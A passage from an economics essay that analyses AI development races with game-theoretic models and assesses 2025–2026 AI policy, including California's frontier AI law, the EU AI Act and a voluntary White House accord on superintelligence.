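Two firms keep improving a technology until each decides to stop permanently. The danger comes only from the more advanced firm's development and ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. At some point the extra profit from getting ahead no longer justifies the danger, and a firm that stops then knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

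That point can still come very late. In one of their examples, a firm's profit depends on its own technology and on its lead over its rival. With the parameters in their graphs, two firms that could bind themselves to stop together would run a 22 percent risk of disaster before stopping. Without such an agreement, the risk is between 44 and 78 percent.

The outcome is worse if news travels slowly. If one firm stops, it falls behind while its unaware rival continues, so both may race until there is a disaster. Faster news usually helps, but it can do harm when the firms distrust each other. In another example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop.

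| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| More than 2.3 periods | They may stop together or race until disaster |
| Between 0.6 and 2.3 periods | They always race until disaster |
| Less than 0.6 periods | Two willing firms can stop, and are less likely to race for ever |

When news that a rival has stopped travels at an intermediate speed, each firm would rather keep going until it sees the other stop, so neither stops first. Once the news travels fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rival that is willing to stop will soon follow. An agreement to pause AI would therefore need fast verification as well as trust, and moderately better monitoring might make things worse. This is consistent with the finding that information increases the danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race, because the information there is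 about how capable rivals are rather than whether they have stopped.

### When growth makes a divided world more dangerous

A severe and lasting policy failure could overturn Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for growth, but division among a fixed number of countries isn't enough. With ten countries, the hazard is about six times as high as the planner would allow, but once the countries start spending on safety, the hazard still falls by about 0.4 percent a year in the long run.

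The result changes if advancing technology gives more decision-makers the power to cause a catastrophe. In the calculation with N countries, the hazard is proportional to N^0.8, and with N fixed, each 1 percent advance in technology lowers it by 0.2 percent. The hazard therefore rises if that advance also increases N by more than 0.25 percent. Technology doubles roughly every 35 years, and an increase of about 19 percent in the number of independent decision-makers over that time is enough to cancel the benefit of growing richer. The number of laboratories able to engineer a deadly virus could easily grow faster than that.

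In such a world, everyone may spend a larger share on safety each year while the danger keeps growing. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, and faster growth brings it sooner. A government could restore the case for growth by limiting access to the most dangerous equipment, because that access matters more here than how rich anyone is.

Danger can also weaken the reasons for caution. Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that stays dangerous after development stops. A firm then keeps going as long as the percentage gain in profit from further development exceeds

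(increase in the hazard)/(discount rate + current hazard)

Suppose another year of development would raise the annual hazard by 0.5 percentage points, and the discount rate is 5 percent. A firm needs a profit gain of 8.3 percent to continue if the hazard is currently 1 percent, but only 3.3 percent if the hazard is already 10 percent. Fudenberg and Koh call this having "nothing left to lose". If a society lets the danger build up, its companies may become less willing to stop, even though stopping has become more urgent.

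### Policy in late 2026

As of 2020, an estimated $100 million a year went specifically to reducing existential risk, a thousandth of the $100 billion a year that Jones considers easy to justify for AI alone. Work on AI safety has grown since then, but only enormous growth would have closed that gap.

California's law on frontier AI, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law most resembles the transparency in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but a rival can't learn from a published safety plan whether a company has stopped building more capable systems. The fines, at most $1 million per violation, are far too small to act as a tax on risk.

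The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer to testing with approval. It lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and order a company to restrict or withdraw one, but a company doesn't need the Commission's permission to release one. The Commission can fine the company up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $100 billion, that is at most $3 billion, which wouldn't deter a release worth $10 billion.

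On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Gan, each company promises to monitor the abilities and alignment of its models and to have an internal team check that these controls work. Each also promises to hire an outside auditor and to set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord resembles mandatory testing, but it is voluntary, sets no penalties and gives no regulator the power to refuse a release. It also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

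Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from speeding up. In his model, if audits led all three companies to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their compute, the companies would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. If they put the same share into safety under a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4 percent.

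His conclusion follows partly from what the model leaves out. A board committee that saw an alarming audit might delay an AI model, and an auditor might persuade an optimistic company that the danger is real. However, the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so a company that slowed down after a bad audit couldn't count on its rivals learning that it had slowed down, or why. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and those meetings could lead to an agreement on speed. But competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's help.
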